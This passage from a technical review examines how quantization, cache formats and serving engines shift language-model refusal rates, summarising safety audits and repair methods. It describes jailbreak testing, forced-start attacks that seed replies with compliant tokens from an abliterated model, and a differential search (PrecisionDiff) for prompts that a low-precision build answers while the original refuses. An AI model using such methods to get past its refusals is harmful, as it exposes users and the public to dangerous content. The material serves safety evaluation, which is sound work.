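Quantization-aware training doesn't protect safety by itself. Chen and colleagues applied one such method, LLM-QAT, to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which already refused harmful requests. They trained it on harmless conversations, and the attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 16.9% at 4 bits. This kind of training rewards the model for reproducing useful answers but doesn't specifically reward refusals. The content of the training seems to matter more than the fact that it happens at low precision.

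OpenAI's safety results are good, with the larger model avoiding unsafe output on 97.9% to 99.3% of jailbreak prompts, depending on the category. But the model card's sections on disallowed content, jailbreaks and bias describe tests of the "default" models without naming a number format. OpenAI probably tested the MXFP4 weights, since those are the ones it released, but the model card could have confirmed this in one sentence.

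The Chinese company Moonshot AI was more explicit about its capability tests, reporting all of Kimi K2 Thinking's benchmark results in INT4. *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* describes quantization-aware training of the experts in INT4 during post-training, which roughly doubled generation speed. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares models, puts the model's size at about 594 GB, compared with just over 1,000 GB for its FP8 predecessor. Testing fewer configurations requires reporting results at the precision users download. Moonshot did this for benchmarks, but its statement doesn't mention safety tests.

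Matching the precision used in an evaluation doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, even on the developer's own service. Moonshot AI warns in its *Kimi K2 Thinking* model card that chatting on kimi.com may not reproduce the published scores, because the chat mode uses fewer tools and steps.

Moonshot went further with Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that it released in 2026. Its model card, which vessl's *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8* reproduces, specifies MXFP4 weights and MXFP8 activations, with quantization-aware training from supervised fine-tuning onward. Hosts therefore know which format Moonshot intends for the activations as well as the weights, although chips without native support for those formats may still compute differently. The card lists dozens of capability scores but no refusal rate for Kimi K3.

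### Repairing a quantized build

Many models already exist in 16 bits, and people will go on quantizing them. Chen and colleagues propose a repair called Q-resafe, which trains a quantized build to answer more like the original:

1. Send each prompt in a calibration set to the original model and to the quantized build. Mark the original's reply as preferred and the quantized build's reply as rejected. This requires no human labels.
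2. Score each weight by multiplying it by its gradient and ignoring the sign. The gradient measures how quickly the model's prediction error changes as the weight changes. A weight of 0.3 with a gradient of 2 scores 0.6, while a weight of 0.02 with a gradient of 5 scores 0.1.
3. Select the highest-scoring weights, 60% of the total by default, and leave the others alone.
4. Train the selected weights to make the preferred replies more likely than the rejected ones. Round the changes to the build's own format before adding them.
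5. Repeat the scoring every 1,000 training steps, because the set of important weights changes.

The training in step 4 uses direct preference optimization (DPO). For each pair of replies, the loss is −log σ(β(*a* − *b*)), where *a* is the increase in the log-probability of the preferred reply since training began, *b* is the corresponding increase for the rejected reply, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, *a* and *b* are both zero and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.01, raising *a* to 50 and lowering *b* to −50 reduces the loss to 0.31.

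The researchers compared Q-resafe with three 4-bit methods that involve some training. They ran the comparison with harmless training data and again with ten harmful examples. The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat were:

| Version | File size | Attack success after harmless data | Attack success after ten harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 12.6 GB | no figure | 50.0% |
| AQLM, 4-bit | 2.8 GB | 18.5% | 77.4% |
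| LLM-QAT, 4-bit | 3.5 GB | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA, 4-bit | 2.8 GB | 42.3% | 85.3% |
| Q-resafe, 4-bit | 3.5 GB | 1.8% | 13.5% |

With harmless data, Q-resafe brought the attack success rate close to the untouched original's 0.3%. On Gemma-7B, the rate was 9.2% for the original, 10.1% with Q-resafe, and 21% to 39% with the three other methods. Repairing Llama took 1.2 GPU-hours and didn't lower its scores for general helpfulness. The repaired file was a quarter larger than the AQLM and QLoRA files, but little more than a quarter of the size of the original.

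Much of the damage that Q-resafe repaired may have come from the training data instead of the rounding. The unquantized FP16 model also became unsafe after training on the ten harmful examples. The study includes no FP16 model trained the same way on harmless data, so its results can't separate the two causes in that case. Many popular builds, including Q4_K_M, involve no such training and may have much less damage to repair.

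The paper compares an attack success rate of 42.4% for 4-bit AWQ, which doesn't train the model, with 0.3% for the original model. But the AWQ figure comes from an attack that varies the sampling settings, so the better baseline is the original's rate under the same setting, 25.1%. AWQ still made the model considerably easier to attack, raising the rate by about 17 percentage points rather than 42. The repair brought the rate down to 25.0%.

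A publisher can't assume that the repair will work equally well on every build. When the team applied it to three other common formats, attack success fell from 19.2% to 5.2% in LLM.int8(), from 23.9% to 5.5% in NF4, and from 35.2% to 6.0% in FP4. Despite these large improvements, about one attack in twenty still succeeded, and a publisher could have learned that only by testing. The repair also treats the original model's reply as the better one even when that model complied with a harmful request, so it can pass on the original's weaknesses.

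### Keeping selected weights at 16 bits

For the AWQ build, Chen and colleagues skipped the training in step 4, kept the safety-critical weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4 bits. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) develop the same idea in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, but choose the weights differently.

They measure how sensitive a model's safety is to each weight by running harmful requests through it, calculating the gradients, and averaging their squares. They calculate the weight's sensitivity on ordinary instructions in the same way, and subtract it:

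safety score = safety sensitivity − β × general sensitivity

When β is 1, the value the researchers mainly use, a weight with a safety sensitivity of 5 and a general sensitivity of 4 scores 1, while a weight with sensitivities of 3 and 0.5 scores 2.5. The second weight ranks higher, even though safety depends on it less, because it matters little for anything else. The researchers calculate a similar score for fairness, using pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, and add the two scores together. They then keep the top 60% of the weights in FP16 and use AWQ to round the others to INT4.

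Keeping 60% of the weights at 16 bits and the other 40% at 4 bits saves much less memory than ordinary 4-bit quantization. The average is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, before counting the scales or any record of which weights are in which format. A model with 70 billion weights would need 98 GB, which is more than the 70 GB of an 8-bit build and too much for a single 80 GB chip.

The researchers tested three models on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests per language. The table gives the share of replies that a judging model labelled safe:

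| Model and language | FP16 or BF16 | 4-bit AWQ | AWQ with protected weights | FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, English | 92.9% | 93.7% | 92.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemma-7B, Korean | 50.9% | 45.3% | 54.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 83.3% | 80.6% | 90.3% | 82.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, English | 87.1% | 87.7% | 88.6% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Korean | 81.3% | 80.2% | 90.1% | 81.0% |

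Protection more than reversed AWQ's safety losses in Korean and Arabic. But Llama's share of safe Korean replies jumped from 15.2% to 66.1%, which is suspicious because a method that preserves original weights should bring a model back towards its original behaviour, not far past it. About 58% of the original Llama's Korean replies were "invalid", meaning irrelevant or nonsensical, and those didn't count as safe. Some of the gain may therefore come from more coherent replies, though it isn't clear why rounding 40% of the weights would make replies more coherent.

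FP8 is a simpler option in this table for a developer who wants to reuse the original's test results. It takes less memory than the protected build and stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original in all three languages, although Gemma's rate of harmful replies on another benchmark rose from 5.4% to 7.7% with FP8. The developer could reduce the number of configurations by supporting FP8 and dropping the methods that change behaviour most. A rule that allowed any 8-bit method would be too loose, because in the same study an 8-bit method called SmoothQuant made Gemma produce almost nothing but invalid replies.

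Protecting fewer weights makes the method more practical. With 20% of the weights at 16 bits, the average is 6.4 bits per weight, and a 70-billion-weight model takes 56 GB. On HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests, this version of Llama gave harmful replies to 20 requests, compared with 29 for the original and 27 for ordinary AWQ, but its accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions fell from 76.5% to 73.8%. The differences on HEx-PHI are fewer than 10 requests, and Al Hakim and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks that adapt to the model, or any model with more than 8 billion weights.

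### Official files and checks on hosts

Users need a way to tell whether they have the build the developer tested. A hash is a short value calculated from a file, and changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes the hash. If the developer publishes the tested build's hash with the safety results, anyone who downloads a build can check whether its hash matches.

The hash should cover the weights separately from the descriptive text, because a hash of the whole file would trigger a false alarm whenever only the description changed. A hash of the weights would also show which publishers' files contain the same build.

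People who use a model through a website or an API can't hash its file because they never receive it. A matching hash also doesn't show how the host stores the key-value cache or how its engine handles activations. The developer can check both with a conformance test, which sends hosts a fixed set of prompts and compares their results with those of the official service. Moonshot's vendor verifier is one such test.

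A conformance test checks safety only if it includes prompts that test safety. A test of whether the model calls outside tools correctly can catch a host whose software garbles the model's output, but a host could pass it while running a build that has lost many of its refusals. Adding harmful requests would take little effort. If the official service refuses 475 of 500 such requests and a host refuses 440, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the developer has reason to investigate. The test would also need harmless requests, to catch excessive refusals.

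### Builds outside the developer's control

Anyone can quantize open weights again, even if the developer released them in 4 bits. VESSL AI did so with Kimi K3. It converted the experts from MXFP4 to INT4, increased the size of the groups that share a scale from 32 weights to 128, and switched the activations to ordinary FP8. The main benefit was speed, with output rising from 278 to 328 tokens per second on the same 16 Nvidia H200 chips.

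Converting one 4-bit format into another introduces new errors. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.75 and another is 0.5, and MXFP4 stores both exactly. INT4 divides the range up to 0.75 into seven steps of 0.107, so it rounds the weight of 0.5 from 4.67 steps to 5, which gives 0.536. Quantization-aware training adapted Kimi K3 to the errors of MXFP4, but not to the errors this conversion adds.

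VESSL checked the new build on four capability benchmarks and reports no safety test. All four scores were within two standard errors of Moonshot's, but this doesn't rule out a real loss. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the score fell by 1.8 points with a margin of error of 5.8, so the true loss could be seven points. VESSL also cautions that its test setup differs from Moonshot's.

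VESSL's suggested launch command stores the cache in FP8 and lists the model under the original's name, "moonshotai/Kimi-K3". A customer who checked the name on such a server would see no sign of the change. The page shows only 569 downloads in a month, but a model this large needs two servers with eight chips each, so a single download could serve many people.

Developers can assess an open model's dangerous capabilities without testing every quantized version that users make. OpenAI argues that tests of open models should reflect the ways other people could modify them. It trained gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests, then trained one copy further on biology and another on hacking. Neither copy reached the "High" capability level at which OpenAI's rules call for stronger precautions. Requantizing the model alone is unlikely to make it more capable than these copies.

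OpenAI's refusal results don't extend in the same way to builds made by others, because rounding can make a model refuse more or less often. An official build still helps the many users who run whatever a program downloads for them, provided the program downloads that build. People who choose another build for its speed don't get this assurance, and neither do customers whose host chooses another build for them.

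Nobody outside the company can quantize a closed model's weights, so the developer can choose to serve only the configurations it has tested. It can also run the safety tests on the same inference engine and chips that serve its customers.

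## How far refusal changes beyond ordinary serving noise

A model can answer the same request differently after a server restart, even when its weights are unchanged. An auditor who compares a BF16 model on one server with a 4-bit build on another will therefore see some changes that rounding did not cause. These changes make up the noise floor, and a difference no larger than that is little reason to repeat a safety test.

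### Restarts, engines and rounding on the same questions

Blagojevich and Sunderland measured background changes and quantization effects on the same questions. They used two models from Cloudflare, Clef-flash with 9 billion weights and Clef with 27 billion, which choose one option from a fixed list instead of writing text. A typical question asks which of 77 purposes a customer's message has, or whether one statement follows from another. Each model answered 2,400 questions in 13 configurations on a single Nvidia GB10 machine. The table shows how many answers changed:

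| What changed | Clef-flash (9B) | Clef (27B) |
|---|---|---|
| Restart, llama.cpp, BF16 | 0 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, BF16 | 0 | 4 |
| Restart, vLLM, FP8 | 5 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, NVFP4 | 20 | 22 |
| Engine, Transformers to llama.cpp | 6 | 16 |
| Engine, Transformers to vLLM | 8 | 13 |
| Batch size, 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel for one type of layer | 10 | 14 |
| BF16 to Q8_0, llama.cpp | 21 | 25 |
| BF16 to FP8, vLLM | 51 | 39 |
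| BF16 to Q4_K_M, llama.cpp | 139 | 84 |
| BF16 to NVFP4, vLLM | 139 | 136 |

The background sources changed 0 to 0.92% of answers, the 8-bit formats changed 0.88 to 2.12%, and the 4-bit formats changed 3.50 to 5.79%. Every 4-bit format changed clearly more answers than any background source did.

The 8-bit results are closer to ordinary serving noise. On the smaller model, Q8_0 changed 21 answers, while restarting the NVFP4 server changed 20. But NVFP4 is a different build running in a different engine, so its restart count doesn't measure the noise in the Q8_0 result. llama.cpp, which ran Q8_0, reproduced its BF16 answers exactly after a restart, so rounding probably accounts for all 21 changes.

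One restart isn't enough to measure serving noise. Blagojevich and Sunderland started Clef's NVFP4 build three times. The second and third runs differed on 4 answers, while the first differed from each of them on 22. The effect of quantization was much steadier, with the three runs differing from the reference model on 137, 139 and 137 answers.

Most of these changes did not affect overall accuracy. On the full set of 31,275 questions, Clef's Q4_K_M build changed 1,000 answers. Of these, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong answer to another, so the build lost only six correct answers overall.

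These figures describe classification decisions, not refusals. Clef reads a question once and picks an option, whereas a chat model selects each token in turn, and a refusal test scores the resulting text. An auditor therefore can't use 0.92% as the noise floor for refusals. The figures also come from one machine and one family of models. They still show that 4-bit rounding can have a much larger effect than restarts when the engine stays the same.

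### Narrow margins

Most of the answers that changed were ones to which the original model had given a relatively low probability. In Clef-flash, the BF16 model gave its most likely option a probability below 70% on 16.3% of the questions. Those questions account for 90% of the changes in the Q4_K_M build and 86% of those in the NVFP4 build.

The formula that Ferrara applies to stereotypes describes this pattern:

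P(flip) = Φ(−|*m*| / σ)

Here *m* is the margin, or gap in score, between two competing answers, and σ is the typical rounding error in that gap. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested the formula on reward models, which score possible replies so that other software can choose between them. For a reward model with 0.6 billion weights in NF4, a common 4-bit format, σ was 1.31. Two margins show how quickly the risk falls:

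- With a margin of 0.5, |*m*|/σ is 0.38, and the chance that rounding reverses the decision is 35%.
- With a margin of 4, |*m*|/σ is 3.05, and the chance is 0.1%.

Across 30 combinations of reward model and 4-bit method, 89 to 100% of reversals involved margins smaller than 2σ. Larger models made fewer such close decisions. Within one family, the share of close decisions fell from 24.9% at 0.6 billion weights to 7.0% at 8 billion. Small models, the ones that fit on phones and laptops, may therefore be more fragile under quantization.

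The formula is better at identifying vulnerable decisions than at counting reversals. It predicted too many reversals in all 30 reward-model settings. For chat models acting as judges, it predicted too few in two of six settings; in one of those two, it predicted 23.6% and the true figure was 37.6%. Kaya cites Razan and Shivam's study of refusals, which found that a model based on random noise also predicted too few reversals of the first token.

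Rounding errors that average zero can still change a refusal rate. Suppose a model narrowly refuses 900 requests and narrowly complies with 100, and rounding reverses a tenth of the decisions in each group. The model loses 90 refusals and gains 10, so its refusal rate falls from 90% to 82%. The rate falls because there were more refusals than compliances to reverse, even though each decision was equally likely to change.

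*Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* (Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama, 2026) proposes instead that quantization mainly shrinks margins. According to Blagojevich and Sunderland, the fitted shrinkage predicts the share of changed answers across 16 models with a median error of one percentage point.

Shrinkage makes it easier for other errors to reverse a choice between two answers. It can't reverse the choice alone, because 70% of a positive margin is still positive. For a margin that starts at 2σ, the formula gives a 2.3% chance of reversal, which rises to 8.1% if the margin first shrinks to 1.4σ.

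The evidence that lower precision shrinks margins is mixed. *HiFA4* (2026), a study of 4-bit attention on Ascend chips, found narrower gaps between the top two tokens even on questions the model still answered correctly. Shewale and colleagues also saw margins shrink under simple INT4 rounding, but adding shrinkage and a constant offset to their formula improved its predictions in only 17 of 30 settings. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Khan and Tiwari tested a classifier with 421 million weights and found that rounding shifted its margins by an offset instead of shrinking them.

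These accounts have different consequences for safety. An offset that lowers the refusal margin by 0.3 on every prompt would reverse every refusal with a margin below 0.3 and create no new refusals. If such offsets were common, most changed labels would move in the same direction, and churn would barely exceed the net shift. We can't tell from the studies of reward models and classifiers whether that happens in chat models.

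### Kaya's paired tests

Kaya tested refusals directly in Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. In the "forced start" setting, the model received 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply from an abliterated copy of the same model. In the "free start" setting, it received 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote the whole reply itself. The original and quantized builds answered the same prompts, so Kaya could compare their labels for each prompt.

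Before testing 4-bit builds, Kaya measured how often labels changed when little should have changed. Running the same BF16 weights again on 100 forced-start prompts gave identical text for both models tested. An 8-bit build of each model then served as a control, because its rounding barely changed the probabilities of ordinary text. The forced-start results were:

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
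|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit replies identical to BF16 | 8% | 35% | 7% |
| Churn at 8 bits | 9.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| Shift in harmful replies at 8 bits | +0.7 points | −1.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Churn at 4 bits | 18.0% | 18.5% | 8.0% |

At 8 bits, 3 to 10% of labels changed, but the changes nearly cancelled out, and none of the three net shifts was distinguishable from zero. The share of changed labels roughly doubled at 4 bits, though ordinary sampling can change about as many. Two sampled runs of the BF16 Llama model disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, while a BF16 run and a 4-bit run disagreed on 19.4%. A large share of changed labels is therefore weak evidence that a build has become less safe.

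The net shifts at 4 bits varied by model and by test. Positive numbers in the next table mean that the 4-bit build gave more harmful or compliant replies than the original:

| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, eight tokens supplied | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| The same requests, no tokens supplied | +2.7 | −2.0 | +0.2 |
| Jailbreak prompts | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |
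| SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests | +3.2 | −5.0 | +3.8 |

The two main findings are Qwen2.5-3B's increase of 6.2 points in the forced start and Llama's fall of 10.3 points on jailbreak prompts. The Llama result comes from these counts:

| | 4-bit complied | 4-bit did not comply |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 complied | 126 | 54 |
| BF16 did not comply | 13 | 207 |

The BF16 model complied with 180 of the 400 prompts and the 4-bit build with 139, a difference of 10.3 percentage points. The 4-bit build stopped complying with 54 prompts and started complying with 13, so churn is 67 / 400, or 16.8%. To test whether the shift could be chance, Kaya looked only at those 67 prompts. If rounding were equally likely to change a label in either direction, about 33 or 34 should have gone each way. A split as uneven as 54 to 13 would happen by chance about once in two million comparisons.

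Llama's 8-bit build complied with jailbreaks 1.3 percentage points less often than the original, a difference that chance could produce. The 4-bit shift is therefore much larger than the shift in Kaya's control.

### Other errors of the same size

A 4-bit build might shift because any disturbance of that size pushes the model in the same direction. Kaya tested this by adding artificial errors to the BF16 weights.

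Suppose rounding turns a weight of 0.33 into 0.30, an error of −0.03. Kaya's "mirror" version reverses the error and makes the weight 0.36. Other versions halve or double the error. Six more versions use random errors, three by shuffling the real errors among nearby weights and three by drawing new errors from a normal distribution with the same overall size. The table shows the resulting shifts, in percentage points:

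| Error added to the weights | Example weight | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the real error | 0.315 | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Real error (the 4-bit build) | 0.30 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Double the real error | 0.27 | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirror | 0.36 | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Random errors, average of six | varies | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The shifts grew with the real error and changed sign when Kaya reversed it, although neither result with the reversed error was significant by itself. Random errors of the same size caused shifts that averaged close to zero. This also makes it unlikely that Qwen2.5-3B complied more often simply because it had more refusals that could change to compliance, since the random errors would then have raised its compliance too.

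The six random versions of Llama shifted by −7.3 to +6.5 points, so an average near zero doesn't make an individual build safe. The three shuffled versions all shifted downward, by an average of 4.8 points, so part of Llama's shift may come from something other than the exact placement of the errors. Three controls of each kind are too few to settle this.

Refusals can shift while likelihood stays almost the same, so a standard quality check can miss the change. In Llama, the half-size error raised perplexity on the original model's replies to harmless prompts by about 0.5%, which a publisher would probably ignore, but compliance with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 percentage points. This version of the model isn't a real 4-bit build.

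Real builds with similar storage also behaved differently. AWQ shifted Qwen2.5-3B by +4.8 points in the forced start but had no clear effect on Llama's response to jailbreaks. Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly but changed 15.8% and 11.5% of the labels.

In the peer-reviewed paper *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that different 3-bit and 4-bit methods tend to make their largest errors on the same texts. This gives some reason to expect more agreement between methods. It is compatible with Kaya's result if some prompts are vulnerable to almost any rounding and the particular errors determine whether the model refuses or complies.

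Kaya's evidence for these two shifts is strong, but the study has one author and covers only three small models. All the main tests used greedy decoding and replies of at most 128 tokens. Kaya was the only human annotator, and the main labelling model was a 4-bit build from the Qwen family. Kaya finalized the plan before collecting the data it covered, but kept the plan in a private repository instead of a public registry. The results show that a 4-bit build can shift by ten points, but not how often this happens in larger models.

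### Compressing the key-value cache

Rounding the cache can affect refusals even if the weights stay in BF16. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested eleven models on 1,894 prompts and found that refusals collapsed at very different precisions. Refusals began to collapse at 6 bits in Qwen models, but not until 2 bits in Gemma.

Xu and colleagues found a similar problem in a cache format that operators can switch on in vLLM. When they stored Qwen2.5-7B's cache in FP8 with the E5M2 layout, the "conditional flip" rate, apparently the share of original refusals that turned into compliance, was 30.3%. This was about 150 times the rate with simulated uniform 8-bit rounding (roughly 0.2%).

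E5M2 and the uniform format both use 8 bits, but the steps between the values they can represent are very different. Between 4 and 8, E5M2 can represent only 4, 5, 6 and 7, so it rounds 5.6 to 6, an error of 0.4. A uniform 8-bit format that covers values up to 8 has steps of 0.063, so its error is at most about 0.03. The result for E5M2 doesn't apply directly to every FP8 cache, because E4M3, another FP8 format, has steps half as large.

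Xu and colleagues attribute the collapses to rounding, which can damage the small number of directions in a model's internal activations that control refusal while leaving most of its language ability intact. Their check uses 20 prompts to predict how a model's refusals will fail and which layers need more precision. The full procedure takes about 35 minutes on one GPU and recovered up to 97% of the lost refusal behaviour, with at most 7% more memory.

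A conditional flip rate isn't comparable with Kaya's shifts because it omits changes from compliance to refusal. But random sampling or a restart would rarely reverse 30% of a model's refusals to ordinary harmful requests, and the simulated 8-bit cache reversed hardly any. An auditor who tested Qwen2.5-7B with a 16-bit cache would have good reason to retest it before an operator switched to E5M2.

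### Changing the engine

Differences between serving engines can also be as large as those from quantization. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five engines with Transformers, using the same weights. For DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a model that writes out its reasoning, vulnerability to the attacks in JailbreakBench varied by 8.9 percentage points depending on the engine.

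This model was also unusually sensitive to the engine in capability tests. It scored 61.9% in Ollama and 78.5% in Transformers on school maths problems, run in FP16 with greedy decoding and one request at a time. Qwen3-4B's score varied by only 0.4 points on the same problems. Reasoning models write many more tokens before they answer, which gives a small numerical difference more chances to change the result.

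Numerical differences explain only part of this variation. Pape and colleagues also trace it to the engines' default settings, such as how they adjust token scores before choosing a token. An auditor can correct such differences by using the same settings in each engine. On a science test, the DeepSeek model's replies were over 9,000 tokens shorter on average in Ollama than in Transformers, so the two tests weren't equivalent.

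Engine changes had much smaller effects in the other two studies. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's tests, changing the engine altered at most 0.67% of answers, perhaps because Clef doesn't generate text. Kaya ran the BF16 versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B in both MLX and llama.cpp. Compliance rates differed between the two engines by 2.5 points for Qwen and 0.8 points for Llama, and neither difference was significant. Auditors should therefore treat the 8.9-point range as a warning that large effects are possible, and shouldn't subtract it from every result.

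Differences between inference engines make some audits hard to interpret. If an auditor runs the original model in one engine and the 4-bit build in another, a ten-point change in attack success may come largely from the change of engine. Readers often can't check for this because few papers report their inference software, as Pape and colleagues found in a survey of 35,000 machine-learning papers.

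Quantization can also make a model more sensitive to ordinary serving conditions. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite Patodiya, who studied servers that reuse stored computation when prompts begin the same way. Repeated runs of the same agent tasks diverged 37.4% of the time in FP16 and 82.5% of the time in Q4_K_M, but were identical when the server did not reuse computation. An auditor should therefore measure the noise floor on the quantized build as well as on the original.

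### Why audits disagree

Published audits reach different conclusions about how quantization affects refusal. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) concludes that compression "systematically degrades guardrails" in small models. Prasad and Pal found that 4-bit builds of seven of nine models were no easier to attack than the originals. Kharinaev and colleagues found that no quantization method was safest for every model.

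*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* includes a request that a model refused in FP16 and answered with a working attack in NF4. This shows that one response changed, but anyone who looks through enough replies will find similar examples, because even Kaya's 8-bit builds changed the labels of 3 to 10% of forced-start prompts without a net shift. The edge-optimization paper's conclusion about compression also combines quantization with pruning, which sets some weights to zero.

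The choice of model explains part of the disagreement. Kaya converted Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B with the same tool and settings, and the two models' largest shifts had opposite signs. Similarly, Shewale and colleagues gave reward models persuasive wrong answers and found that NF4 made one family easier to fool and another harder.

Results also differ between builds of the same model made with the same named method. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama 3.2 3B refused about 22 points less often than the original. In Kaya's tests, the AWQ build of that model showed no clear shift, and the GPTQ build complied with jailbreaks 5.2 points less often. The studies used different prompts, conversion software and serving software, so users can predict little from the method's name. For Q4_K_M, both studies found only small net changes in refusal. Kaya's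 Q4_K_M files didn't use an importance matrix, an optional table llama.cpp uses to decide which weights to round more carefully, so builds with one may behave differently.

The choice of prompts can determine the result, even for a single build. The 4-bit Llama build showed no shift in compliance when Kaya supplied the start of a compliant reply, but a large drop when the model had to respond to a jailbreak itself. An auditor who ran only one of these tests would have concluded either that quantization had no effect or that it made the model comply much less. The margin formula gives a possible explanation, because each set of prompts contains a different mixture of decisions with narrow and wide margins.

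Judges can disagree about how large a shift is. For Qwen2.5-3B in the forced start, harmful replies rose by 6.2 points according to Kaya's main judge, 11.0 according to a second judge, and 19.4 according to Kaya's own labels. Much of the gap came from replies that reached the 128-token limit. The main judge usually required harmful content in the text, while Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to provide it. The 95% confidence interval for Kaya's estimate is wide, from 6.0 to 33.4 points.

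Broken output causes a different scoring problem. When Al Hakim and colleagues used SmoothQuant on Gemma-7B, 99.8% of replies to harmful English prompts were invalid, and none counted as safe or unsafe. An auditor who reported only the safe or only the unsafe replies would have judged this build either a total failure or perfectly safe, depending on which count they chose.

Quantizing a judge model can also change its decisions. In Shewale and colleagues' tests, converting a Qwen2.5-7B judge to INT4 changed 6.4% of its decisions, although its accuracy moved by only 0.07 points. Auditors can limit this problem by using the same copy of the judge to score both the original and the quantized model.

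Small samples make all these disagreements worse. For a paired comparison, the margin of error for the shift is roughly 1.96 × √(churn / number of prompts). With churn of 17%, the margin is about 4 percentage points for 400 prompts and 8 for 100. Two properly run audits of 100 prompts each could therefore measure shifts of +5 and −5 percentage points for a build whose true shift is zero.

Large early results also tend to shrink when retested on new prompts. In Kaya's first set of 200 jailbreaks, the 4-bit Qwen3-4B build complied 10.0 percentage points more often than the original. On the 400 new prompts, the increase was 3.8 points and no longer significant after Kaya corrected for the number of tests. Llama's drop in compliance also shrank, from 14.5 points to 10.3, but remained clear.

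The chat template, which marks where each turn begins and ends, is a less obvious source of disagreement. Llama's template inserts the current date, so two auditors who run the same test on different days send slightly different prompts unless they fix the date, as Kaya did. Qwen2.5's template adds a default system prompt, which gives the model background instructions. Some engines apply their own version of a template. Pape and colleagues avoided this by formatting the prompts beforehand.

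Quantization can damage a model's ability to follow the template. In 10.5% of its replies to harmless prompts, Kaya's MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B failed to end its turn and went on to invent a message from the user. The other builds tested never did this on harmless prompts. Expanding the rounded weights back to BF16 reduced the rate only to 8.5%, so most of the failures come from the rounded weights themselves. Park, Kim and Lee (2026) studied a related weakness in a peer-reviewed paper, *Quantization Breaks the Format*. According to Kaya, they began the model's turn with the start of a compliant reply and found that failures in 2-bit GGUF builds occurred mostly in the smallest models. An auditor who sends only ordinary user messages would not test for that weakness.

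## Whether red-teaming results carry over between precisions

Red-teamers look for failures too rare to affect an average refusal rate, and such a failure may occur at only one precision. Suppose a BF16 model and its 4-bit version each fail on one jailbreak in 10,000, but not the same ones. A test with 500 jailbreaks has only about a 5% chance of finding a failure in a given version, so both versions will probably show no failures. A red team that worked only on the BF16 model might find and fix its failures, but users of the 4-bit version would still be exposed to that version's failures.

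Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that safety tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions of requests a day. They estimate each test prompt's chance of producing a harmful answer, then extrapolate from the highest values to a much larger number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast misuse risk among 90,000, the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. An auditor could make the same forecast for two builds, but it would be too imprecise to reveal a modest difference between them.

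### Searching for prompts that divide two precisions

Wang and colleagues searched for such differences directly. Their program, PrecisionDiff, which they presented in April 2026, uses differential testing, a method from software engineering in which testers give two versions of a program the same input and compare the results. Here the two versions are the same weights run at two precisions:

1. Send the same prompt, based on a harmful request, to both versions.
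2. Label each reply as a refusal or as compliance.
3. Record a disagreement if the higher-precision version refuses and the lower-precision version complies.
4. Choose another prompt for the same request, guided by how both versions responded, and repeat up to 500 times.

The main tests used greedy decoding. As a control, the team loaded two copies at the same precision and got identical outputs, so the disagreements came from the change in precision.

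The team took 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and tested four chat models with about 7 billion weights each. The table shows the share of requests for which the search found at least one disagreement:

| Model | BF16 refuses, FP16 complies | BF16 refuses, INT16 complies | INT16 refuses, INT8 complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco 7B | 78.0% | 84.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama-2 7B | 68.0% | 64.0% | 98.0% |
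| Mistral-7B | 96.0% | 94.0% | 100.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 94.0% | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| Average | 84.0% | 83.4% | 99.5% |

A fifth model, Llama-3 8B, appears only in tests with random sampling, where the search succeeded on 96 to 100% of requests.

With a limit of 200 steps per request, random search found a disagreement for one request (2.0%) on Vicuna and none on Llama-2. With the same limit, PrecisionDiff found disagreements for 72.0% of requests on Vicuna and 68.0% on Llama-2.

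### How much the 84% shows

A request counts toward the 84% if the BF16 and FP16 versions disagree at any step of the search, so the figure is not the share of harmful prompts on which they disagree. If every step had an independent 0.37% chance of producing a disagreement, 500 steps would reach 84%. The real steps are not independent, because each builds on the last, but the calculation shows how rare disagreements could add up to a high success rate.

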